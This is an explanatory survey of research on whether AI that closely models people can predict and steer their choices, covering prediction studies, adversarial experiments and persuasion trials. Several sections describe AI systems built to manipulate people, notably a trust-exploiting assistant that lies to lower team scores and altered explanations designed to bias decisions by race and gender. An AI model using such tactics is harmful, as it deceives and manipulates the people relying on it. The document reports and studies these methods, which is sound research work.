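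### Publishing a range instead of choosing

People consult an oracle because they want to act on its answers, so Heitzig is less concerned about the influence of those answers than about the oracle's choice between accurate ones. He proposes a fixed rule under which the oracle publishes the smallest range of probabilities that remains correct however readers narrow it down.

In simple cases, one end of the range is the event's probability with no forecast, and the other is the accurate announcement reached by starting from that probability and correcting repeatedly. If the concert has a 40 per cent chance of selling out without a forecast, the oracle would answer "0.4 to 0.6", and if the first bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run without one, it would answer "0 to 0.3". This assumes that a higher announcement never lowers the event's probability, and that announcing a range never has a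 more extreme effect than announcing some single number within it.

The oracle then has no choice to make, but its designer must still choose which rule it follows. In Heitzig's example, a founder's startup has a 40 per cent chance of success if she hears no forecast. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate if announced. The smallest-range rule gives a range that includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. A rule that requires the range to include every accurate forecast gives "0.1 to 0.9". Heitzig calls the choice between these rules a real modelling decision. If the founder hears the wider range, her chance of success is about 41 per cent, almost the same as with no forecast.

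## Why might an AI that models people closely be able to steer them?

The forecasters in the bank and concert examples could influence people only by publishing a number. An AI that talks with people, or chooses what they see, has many more ways to do so. Several writers have argued that such an AI could steer people if it modelled them closely enough.

### The claim and a sceptic

The best-known version of this argument is in Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, internet companies first collected data on people's behaviour to sell predictions of it, such as which advertisement someone would click. They then found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. One of her examples is the phone game Pokémon Go, whose makers charged businesses to draw players to their premises. Zuboff argues that companies want control partly because it makes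 their predictions more accurate, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. But her example also shows that steering people can require little modelling of them. To bring more players to a restaurant, the game's makers only needed to know that players go where the game rewards them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues more directly from prediction to control. In a 2020 speech at Davos, he expressed the danger as a formula in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to "hack" humans. He said a system that understands people better than they understand themselves could both predict and manipulate their feelings and decisions. All three terms in the formula help a system predict people, but none covers what it can do to them.

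In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. Good predictors tend to agree because their predictions are tested against the same events, while good steerers may aim for very different outcomes. Because this definition treats prediction and steering as separate abilities, it doesn't imply that a system that can predict can also steer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to be very good at both.

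The writer Cory Doctorow replied to Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks critics have taken the industry's sales talk too literally, and that companies' power over people comes mostly from monopoly. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is finding people who were already inclined to do something. A company that shows refrigerator advertisements to people shopping for a refrigerator will sell more refrigerators without changing anyone's mind. As in the umbrella problem, the company profits from a passive prediction.

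### Four premises

The argument is easier to assess when split into premises. Suppose an electricity company's AI wants households to run their washing machines at night. It can steer them by modelling them if:

1. It can predict how they will respond to each thing it might do, such as sending a particular message.
2. It can search the possible messages and find one that gets the response it wants.
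3. Its messages affect whatever determines when people do their washing.
4. Neither the households nor anyone else cancels the effect, for example by ignoring the messages or sending opposite ones.

The earlier examples each failed one of the first three conditions, in order. The doctors' records predicted survival but not the effect of the drug, the door with the hash function was easy to model but hard to open, and the gardener's heater never reached the tea. The fourth condition is about people resisting and rivals competing.

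Steering requires the premises to hold only roughly, while control requires them to hold very well. If one message persuades 3 per cent of households and another 2 per cent, an AI that can tell which is more persuasive can win over 10,000 more households in every million by sending that one. It only needs to predict how the group will respond, not which households will be persuaded.

Predicting which message each person will respond to can help an AI persuade more people. Suppose half of households have a 20 per cent chance of responding to a message about money, the other half have the same chance of responding to one about pollution, and nobody responds to the wrong message. Sending everyone the same message would persuade 10 per cent of households. An AI that always chose the right message would persuade 20 per cent, and one that chose correctly 60 per cent of the time would persuade 12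 per cent.

The rest of this section concerns the first premise. Researchers' tests of how well AI predicts people differ in whether they cover groups or individuals, and in whether they cover what people do without an intervention or how they respond to one.

### Predicting someone's next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, trained further on about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments included gambling tasks, memory tests and learning problems, all written out as text. Centaur was trained to predict only people's responses, not the instructions.

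Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur was given everything a participant had done so far and predicted the next choice. Its average log-likelihood was equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama on problems unlike those in Centaur's training, including logical reasoning.

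These predictions are about individuals and partly about their responses, because the experimenter sets the rewards that participants react to. But predicting the next choice accurately doesn't show that a model can identify what would make someone choose differently. Suppose a participant picks the left of two gambling machines 55 times, then switches to the right one for 45 choices because the left one has stopped paying. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but it contains no information about why the person switched, which someone would need to know to cause a switch.

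Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, made this objection and tested it by letting Centaur run alone, so that each choice depended on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task, one machine paid 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the rates swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of simulated learners better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less well to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that now paid less often. In a card-sorting test it had not been trained on, it made many more errors than people do.

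The two teams reported different results on a third task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, running alone, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce people's extra exploration in the longer games. They measured different things, so both results could be correct, but the second tests more directly how behaviour changes with the situation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the related possibility that some of Centaur's success comes from learning the particular datasets.

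How much this matters depends on how far ahead the AI has to plan. An AI that sees each response before choosing its next action could revise its plan as it goes, so it would mostly need to predict the next response well. An AI that had to plan a whole campaign in advance would depend on simulations of the kind that went wrong here.

### Simulating particular people

Other researchers simulate individual people using what those people have told them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model some of this information about each person, removing questions that gave away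 the answers, and told it to answer as that person would. The paper first appeared in 2024, but the figures below come from a later version that used Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the simulation was based on | Answers matched in a general social survey | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in money games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic details** | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| **Interview** | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
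| **Other survey answers** | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| **Interview and survey answers** | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| **The same person two weeks later** | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always guessing the most common survey answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, so knowing details such as someone's age, race and politics added only about one point. The interview and survey answers together added more than 13 points. The simulation still matched 67.1 per cent of answers when a random 80 per cent of the interview transcript was removed.

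The survey and personality results are strong evidence that AI can predict individuals, but they involve passive predictions of what people will say when asked. The money games are closer to behaviour, and the extra information didn't help there. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations' error. The simulated players also acted more like people who care only about their earnings than the real players did. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' choices had an error of 0.24, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

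A second large study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), had less success predicting individuals. It used a public dataset of people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. It made a "digital twin" of each person by giving their answers to a language model, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. On average, a twin's answer differed from its human's by about 25 per cent of the scale. Twins based only on demographic details did equally well, and a model given no information about the person was off by about 27 per cent.

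The full twins were better at telling people apart. Across participants, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real answers, compared with 0.15 for demographic twins. Correlation and accuracy can differ because twins can rank two people correctly while getting both answers wrong. For example, if two people rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7, twins that answer 3 and 5 are each off by one point but still show who scored higher.

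Even a weak correlation of 0.20 could help an AI steer a crowd. An AI that sorted the electricity company's households into the two equal groups with that correlation would be right 60 per cent of the time. This would raise the share persuaded from 10 to 12 per cent, or by 20,000 households in a million. The company still could not count on persuading any particular household.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Park and colleagues used a newer model and interviews as well as questionnaires, and their questions came from a standard survey. When they repeated one of the tests from Peng and colleagues' digital-twin study, their full simulations agreed more often with the real person (73 per cent) than with a simulation of no particular person (64 per cent), whereas Peng and colleagues had found the opposite for their twins. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including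 Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement, and their new studies are a better test of situations that are new to a model.

The computer scientist Ben Recht distinguishes forecasts of something countable, such as votes cast, from measurements of something vaguer, such as how people say they would vote today. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, sees nothing wrong with using a model to make forecasts, but is puzzled that anyone expects simulated people to replace real ones in surveys. Someone who wants to steer people usually cares about the votes cast, and a simulation that matches survey answers is only indirect evidence that it can predict those.

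### From one game to another

A simulation that works across different situations would be more useful for steering than one that matches answers to familiar questions. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries. The participants had played economic games in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or invest with one. The games had ten roles in all, since the two players in some games have different parts.

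Jackson and colleagues asked a language model to play games after giving it a short list of trait scores instead of a life story. One such list, which they call a *type vector*, might read "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". For each game, they then looked for the mixture of types that came closest to the spread of human choices. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were nearly enough for this. These results are about groups, and they show how well the method can fit data the researchers already had, which is easier than forecasting.

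The test on individuals is more informative. For people who had played at least five roles, the researchers left out one game, found the type that best fitted the person's other choices, and used it to predict the missing one. The average error was about 22 per cent smaller than if they had guessed that the person would do the same as a randomly chosen other player. It was 11 per cent larger than the error of a conventional statistical model, which had the advantage of learning from other people's choices in the missing game. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of the type vectors, because the researchers used whichever number of traits turned out best for each game.

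A new game is a new situation, so this is a step towards predicting how a particular person would respond to different actions. But the games differ far more than two messages about washing machines do. The fit varied a lot between people, and for 448 of the 1,734 individuals no type came within 10 per cent of the available range on average. Many of the games were played in classrooms for no real money. The traits may not mean what their names suggest, because even scores for how much milk someone takes in coffee improved the fit over using no traits at all.

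### Forecasting the effect of an intervention

In the studies most directly relevant to the first premise, researchers ask a model to predict how an experiment will affect people. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many different Americans, some after reading the text shown to one experimental group and others after reading the text shown to another. The predicted effect was the difference between the two sets' average answers.

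The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the collection. Memorization doesn't explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when the model's training data ended. These predictions are action-conditional, but they are about groups.

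GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. It is now an old model, so newer ones may do better. Even an AI that is only as accurate as GPT-4 could assess thousands of messages in the time a panel of human forecasters takes to assess a few. That speed would help it search for a message that works, which is the second premise.

The model also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. This matters less for choosing between messages than for deciding whether any of them is worth sending. If three messages would raise night-time washing by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects and identify the best message, but the company will get only a fifth of the increase it expected. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in their five experiments. Their best simulations' predictions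 had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but were typically 4.9 times too large.

A high correlation across many experiments can also come from predicting which topics people are easily influenced on. Someone trying to steer people usually has a fixed goal and has to choose between ways of reaching it. Megastudies are closer to this situation because they test many interventions against the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, and found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) concludes that anyone using such forecasts to design experiments should first check them, including the predicted effect sizes, against human results in the new setting.

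There is some evidence about behaviour outside surveys. According to *The AI interviewer*, one team forecast the results of 276 economics field experiments, which study people in everyday settings, with about 78 per cent accuracy. More training may improve predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and report that its predictions then matched people's responses 36 per cent more closely in studies outside its training data.

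Models are worse at predicting effects that depend on who receives the intervention or on the circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, the message about money might work on poorer households but not on richer ones, and an AI would have to predict this to choose the right message for each household.

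Models can also mispredict the effects of unfamiliar interventions. People tend to stay with an option selected for them in advance, and companies often use this *default effect* to influence choices. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, which was probably described in the model's training data, but none in a newly designed one. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examined models that predict people's judgements from descriptions of a task. These models often relied on accidental patterns in the data, and under new conditions they sometimes predicted the reverse of the true relationship. Standard checks on held-out data didn't reveal the problem. An AI searching for the most effective message would be likely to encounter such errors, because a message that looks unusually good may be one whose effect the model overestimates.

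The first premise therefore has good support for groups and familiar kinds of intervention. There is much less evidence about how a particular person's response would differ from one action to another. These differences are hard to measure because researchers can't observe how a household that read the message about money would have responded to the one about pollution instead. They can still test a model's choices by having it pick a message for each household, then sending the chosen message to a random half of the households and the other message to the rest. If the first half responds more, the model has some ability to match messages to households.

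## What happened when models of people were used to steer their choices?

In several experiments, researchers fitted a model to the behaviour of one group of people, used it to find ways to push behaviour in a chosen direction, and tested those methods on another group. These experiments tested prediction, search and influence together. The tasks were simple, and none of the programs used conversation to persuade people.

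### Hiding rewards

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a game with 100 rounds. In each round, the player chooses the left or the right square and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program decides whether each square will pay. The program is designed to make the player choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it can't reward the target every time and never reward the other square. But players see only the result for the square they chose, so they never learn about a reward on the other one.

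The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fitted a neural network to the records of 484 people who had played the game under other reward schedules. The network learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the *adversary*, to place the rewards. It practised against the first network, because training took far more games than people could play.
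3. They had 157 new people play against the adversary. The first network kept track of each person's game, and the adversary used this information to place the rewards for the next round.

The new players chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone indifferent between the squares. The adversary had achieved a rate of 76.4 per cent in simulation.

Its main tactic was to put the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If all 25 rewards fall on rounds when the player has only a 10 per cent chance of choosing it, the player will find 2.5 of them on average, compared with 12.5 for someone who chooses at random. This tactic needs only a passive prediction. Even predicting that the player will repeat their last choice would be enough to hide many rewards from someone who rarely switches.

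Other tactics depended on how players responded to rewards. The adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target, then made them less frequent to save some for later, and briefly increased them if the player strayed. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing. With these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

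The model predicted a shift of 26.4 percentage points from indifference, and real players shifted by 20, about three-quarters of that. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the training data. They also note that an adversary can create situations that the training data don't cover, where the model's predictions may be poor, and they used small networks to limit this problem. The way they chose the adversary may also have widened the gap. They trained 18 versions, tested each at nine stages of training and kept the one that did best in simulation, which favours versions that exploit the model's errors. The experiment can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

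Using the wrong model cost much more. The researchers trained another adversary for players who follow *Q-learning*, a standard model of learning from rewards. A Q-learner estimates the value of each option and updates the estimate for whichever option it has just chosen:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

If α is 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.4 after no reward. The Q-learner usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. The adversary trained for Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but got the network fitted to people to choose it only 58.1 per cent of the time. In simulations, the adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time.

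### Causing mistakes and winning trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other tasks. In the first, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could choose only when the rare symbol appeared, and received no information about how the person was doing. The researchers fitted the model to 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order and made 9.5 errors on average. The 139 new people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7, or 23 per cent more. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols near the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to respond to them by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because people could have stayed alert through a single short burst of rare symbols.

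The other task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units of money and decides how much to give to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. The researchers fitted a model to data from 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments. They then used the model to train two adversaries to play the trustee, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' total earnings equal.

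The first adversary gained people's trust with large early repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee. This doesn't show how much it changed their behaviour, since a trustee can also earn more by keeping more of what it receives. The fair adversary, which played against 155 people, provides clearer evidence of steering. It repaid more, and they invested more as the game went on. The gap between the two players' earnings was also smaller than with either of the other trustees. Both adversaries did slightly worse against people than in simulation.

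### The Choice Engineering Competition

The game with the two squares came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice can steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule of rewards, a program that adapted to the player's choices, or both. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rules. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them on people, but an entrant with a model could use simulation to search for a good one.

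Dan and Loewenstein simulated a player that was a Q-learner to show what a model could add. Their rule of thumb was to put all the target's rewards at the start of the game and all the other option's at the end, because first impressions tend to last. For the wrong model they used CATIE, a different account of human choice.

| How they designed the schedule | Target chosen, fixed schedule | Target chosen, adaptive schedule |
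|---|---|---|
| **With the right model** | 64% | 70% |
| **With a rule of thumb** | 55% | not tested |
| **With the wrong model** | 53% | 52% |

A model therefore helped only if it was right, and the rule of thumb did slightly better than the wrong model. Even a program designed with the right model of the player produced the intended choice only 70 per cent of the time. These figures don't measure how closely people resemble Q-learners.

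The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. The winner was RaCaS, a hand-designed algorithm described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). According to *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by one of the winners, the idea came from informal tests on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic of the rewards. RaCaS gives players a pattern to discover. It first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target. The other option's rewards appear mostly while the player is following the pattern, or in the last few rounds.

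The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. With the same team's best fixed schedule, people chose it about 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the result for the winning fixed schedule. Adapting to the player therefore increased choices of the target by about as much with people as it had in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations.

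Following the pattern did not increase players' earnings. RaCaS players earned about 25 cents in rewards on average, no more than they could have expected from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the others.

RaCaS steered players strongly as a group, but it moved some much further than others and fell well short of controlling individuals. The effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in how often players chose the target. If those rates were normally distributed, about one player in eight would have chosen the target no more than half the time.

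The contest's result depends on which models people happened to enter, so it doesn't show that intuition beats models in general. The explanation of why RaCaS won also comes from its own designers. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which used a fitted model, reached 70 per cent in the same game with different players, so the two methods did about equally well. RaCaS also relied on predictions about people, though its designers never fitted them to data. The designers expected players to stay with a pattern and to miss rewards on the option they were ignoring.

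It is also unclear how much of the effect came from players liking patterns. RaCaS hid the other option's rewards, so players had good reason to think that option gave rewards less often, and ordinary learning from rewards would also have drawn them to the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate several possible explanations, including a liking for predictability and a feeling of control.

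RaCaS shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations, far more than most attempts to influence people's choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research on nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as a different default option. After correcting for the tendency to publish only successful studies, that analysis estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In the game, however, a program decided everything players could learn about their two options, and few advertisers or governments have that much power over what people see.

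### Changing the explanation but not the advice

The way an AI explains its advice can affect what people decide. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this in four tasks. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. An AI recommended an answer and scored how much each feature of the case, such as the person's education, counted for or against that answer.

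Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to such explanations, some of which had randomly altered scores. They then trained a small neural network for each task to predict people's decisions. The networks correctly predicted 74 per cent of decisions on income, 79 per cent on reoffending, 65 per cent on bias and 76 per cent on toxicity, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

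Li and Yin then used the networks to design misleading explanations. For each case, they picked the answer they wanted people to give, and a program adjusted the explanation's scores step by step to make that answer more likely according to the network. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation, which stayed unchanged. In the income task, they wanted people to answer "more than 50,000 dollars" for every man and "less" for every woman. In the reoffending task, they wanted people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

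Li and Yin tested the altered explanations on 310 new people, comparing them with people who saw standard explanations. They measured fairness by the gap in error rates between groups. For example, if participants wrongly judge 30 per cent of low-earning men to be high earners but only 20 per cent of low-earning women, the gap is 10 percentage points. Decisions about income and reoffending were significantly less fair when measured by false positives (wrongly answering yes). Decisions about bias in texts, where the aim was to make people harder on Democratic-leaning texts than on Republican-leaning ones, were significantly less fair when measured by false negatives. The evidence for toxicity was only marginal. The altered explanations shifted decisions, but only three of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect.

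Li and Yin also used the same networks to help people. When they altered explanations to encourage the answers most likely to be correct, people's accuracy rose significantly in every task except toxicity, where it was already above 80 per cent.

One of the clear harmful effects came from the least accurate network, which was right about only 65 per cent of decisions. As with the electricity company's messages, shifting a group's average doesn't require predicting every decision correctly. However, the experiment doesn't show that a model was necessary, because Li and Yin compared their explanations with standard ones, not with ones altered by hand for the same purpose. Those might have worked equally well.

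People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice the manipulation. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare the two.

### An assistant that lies

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, compared two models of trust by using each to attack human teams. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. Team members first answered each question alone, then discussed it and saw the assistant's answer. Each member then divided points among the three members and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly, so it did well if its members learned whom to trust.

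For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. In the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score by choosing when to lie and when to tell the truth. It couldn't lie too often, because the team would stop trusting it. When it lied and the team's most accurate member so far was also wrong, it gave the same answer as that member.

The first attacker used a psychological model in which trust depends on the number of times the assistant has been right, s, and wrong, f. A person's average trust is

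(1 + as) / (2 + as + bf),

where a and b measure how strongly the person reacts to successes and failures. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust level of 9/12, or 0.75. Two more wrong answers reduce it to 9/14, or about 0.64. The model then scales each person's trust in the assistant and the team members so that it adds up to 1.

The second attacker used a neural network fitted to records of how teams divided their points. The network used the results of the last five rounds to predict people's allocations. It predicted them better than the psychological model, which did worse than assuming that everyone got an equal share.

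Both attackers reduced team scores compared with the first ten rounds. The reduction was statistically significant for the neural network, which attacked 13 teams (p < 0.01), but not for the psychological model, which attacked 12 (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was also significant (p < 0.05).

This result is weak evidence that a better predictor is better at steering. The experiment had only two models and a small number of teams, and the attackers differed in more than how well they predicted. The psychological attacker planned to the end of the game and tried to maximise the damage compared with having no assistant. The neural-network attacker planned five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the team's score.

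The experiment also doesn't show how much either model contributed. An assistant that lied at random would also have lost the teams points, but no team was given one for comparison. Teams facing the neural-network attacker gave its answers fewer points as the game went on, but Musaffar and colleagues think this came too late to prevent most of the harm. They expect the attack to be largely ineffective outside the laboratory because it depends on information about who has been right so far, which in real decisions often comes much later or not at all.

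### Images designed for particular neurons

Neuroscientists have used predictive models to steer the activity of particular neurons, which is much narrower than steering a choice. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network that predicts how sites in V4, part of the brain's visual system, respond to an image. With it, they created images designed to make chosen sites in monkeys' brains as active as possible. These images pushed activity above the levels that occur naturally. The method could also control many sites partly independently, though the researchers described it as "not yet perfect". In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested a related method that alters ordinary images instead of creating new ones.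 They aimed it at neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing.

Images created this way can look very unlike the photographs that researchers use to fit their models. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, measured how such differences affect predictions, using recordings from V4 in three macaques. They fitted models to the neurons' responses to images of objects placed on natural backgrounds. The predicted and actual responses correlated above 0.6 at 85 per cent of sites for new images of the same kind, but at only 38 per cent for computer-generated abstract patterns. Models fitted to the abstract patterns instead were better at predicting responses to those patterns, but predicted almost nothing about responses to the natural-looking images.

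An adversary creates the same problem when it puts players in situations missing from the training data. This problem is consistent with the success of the 2019 experiment because the tests are different. A model only has to find some images that make a neuron very active to pass the 2019 test, but to get a high correlation it also has to predict which abstract patterns produce more activity than others.

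The method works to some extent in people. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, fitted a separate model to the brain scans of each of eight people, who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs, and averaged the models' predictions. From 72,000 photographs, they selected the ones predicted to produce the most activity in a brain area that responds to faces, and did the same for an area that responds to bodies and one that responds to words. They also generated new images for the same purpose. In scans of six new people, these images produced significantly more activity in the target areas than images predicted to produce average activity. The difference was generally larger where the model was more accurate.

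Gu and colleagues then fitted a model to each of the six people, using about 2 per cent as much data as for the original eight, and designed new images for each person's face area. In that area, the personalised images did not do significantly better than the group's images or those designed for other participants. Computer-generated personalised images did better in some later face areas, but personalised selections of photographs had no advantage, and in one area the group's photographs did better.

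More activity in a face area doesn't mean that someone will judge or choose differently. Research on *adversarial images* comes closer to testing whether people's judgments or choices change. These are images altered slightly so that a neural network mislabels them, for example calling an elephant a clock. People usually seem unaffected, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that such changes can influence what people perceive.

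Images designed to fool networks can influence people's choices even if people don't classify them as the networks do. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports five experiments on how far people agree with networks' labels for such images. Agreement varied greatly between people and images, and much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour and on the short list of answers available. It fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for such details of the experiments' design. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with it.

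## Do persuasive AI systems succeed by modelling the person they talk to?

In conversation, an AI can ask what someone thinks, answer objections and change its arguments along the way, which gives it more ways to influence people than a schedule of rewards or an altered image. If AI persuades by modelling each person closely, trials of conversation should show it. In several very large trials, AI often changed people's opinions, but extra information about each person usually made little difference.

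### AI against expert persuaders

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the policy by text for up to ten turns with a persuader, without knowing whether the persuader was a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

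The researchers gave most of the human persuaders a good chance of doing well. The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people took part, and so did 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a £1,000 prize. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

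| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random members of the public** | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Best performers from the tournament** | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters** | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Debaters after coaching** | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The most persuasive person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

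The fourth experiment measured an action. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by about 17 pence. (A later version of the paper puts the gap at 14.7 pence instead of 10.8.)

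In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, typically five to ten months after their conversations. The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

### More facts, faster

In the experiments on opinions, the researchers told the AI to supply information, which doesn't require a profile of the person. The AI could supply a lot of it, producing 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply.

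To test whether reply length and speed mattered, the researchers limited one group of AI persuaders to about 51 words per reply and made them wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI could still read everything the participant wrote, so if its advantage had come mainly from understanding people better, some of it should have survived. The test isn't perfect, because a short reply also leaves less room to use whatever the AI has worked out about someone.

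The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the persuader understood them fell by only 7. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

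The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 per cent, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of around five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims and did no better. The experiment also varied length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

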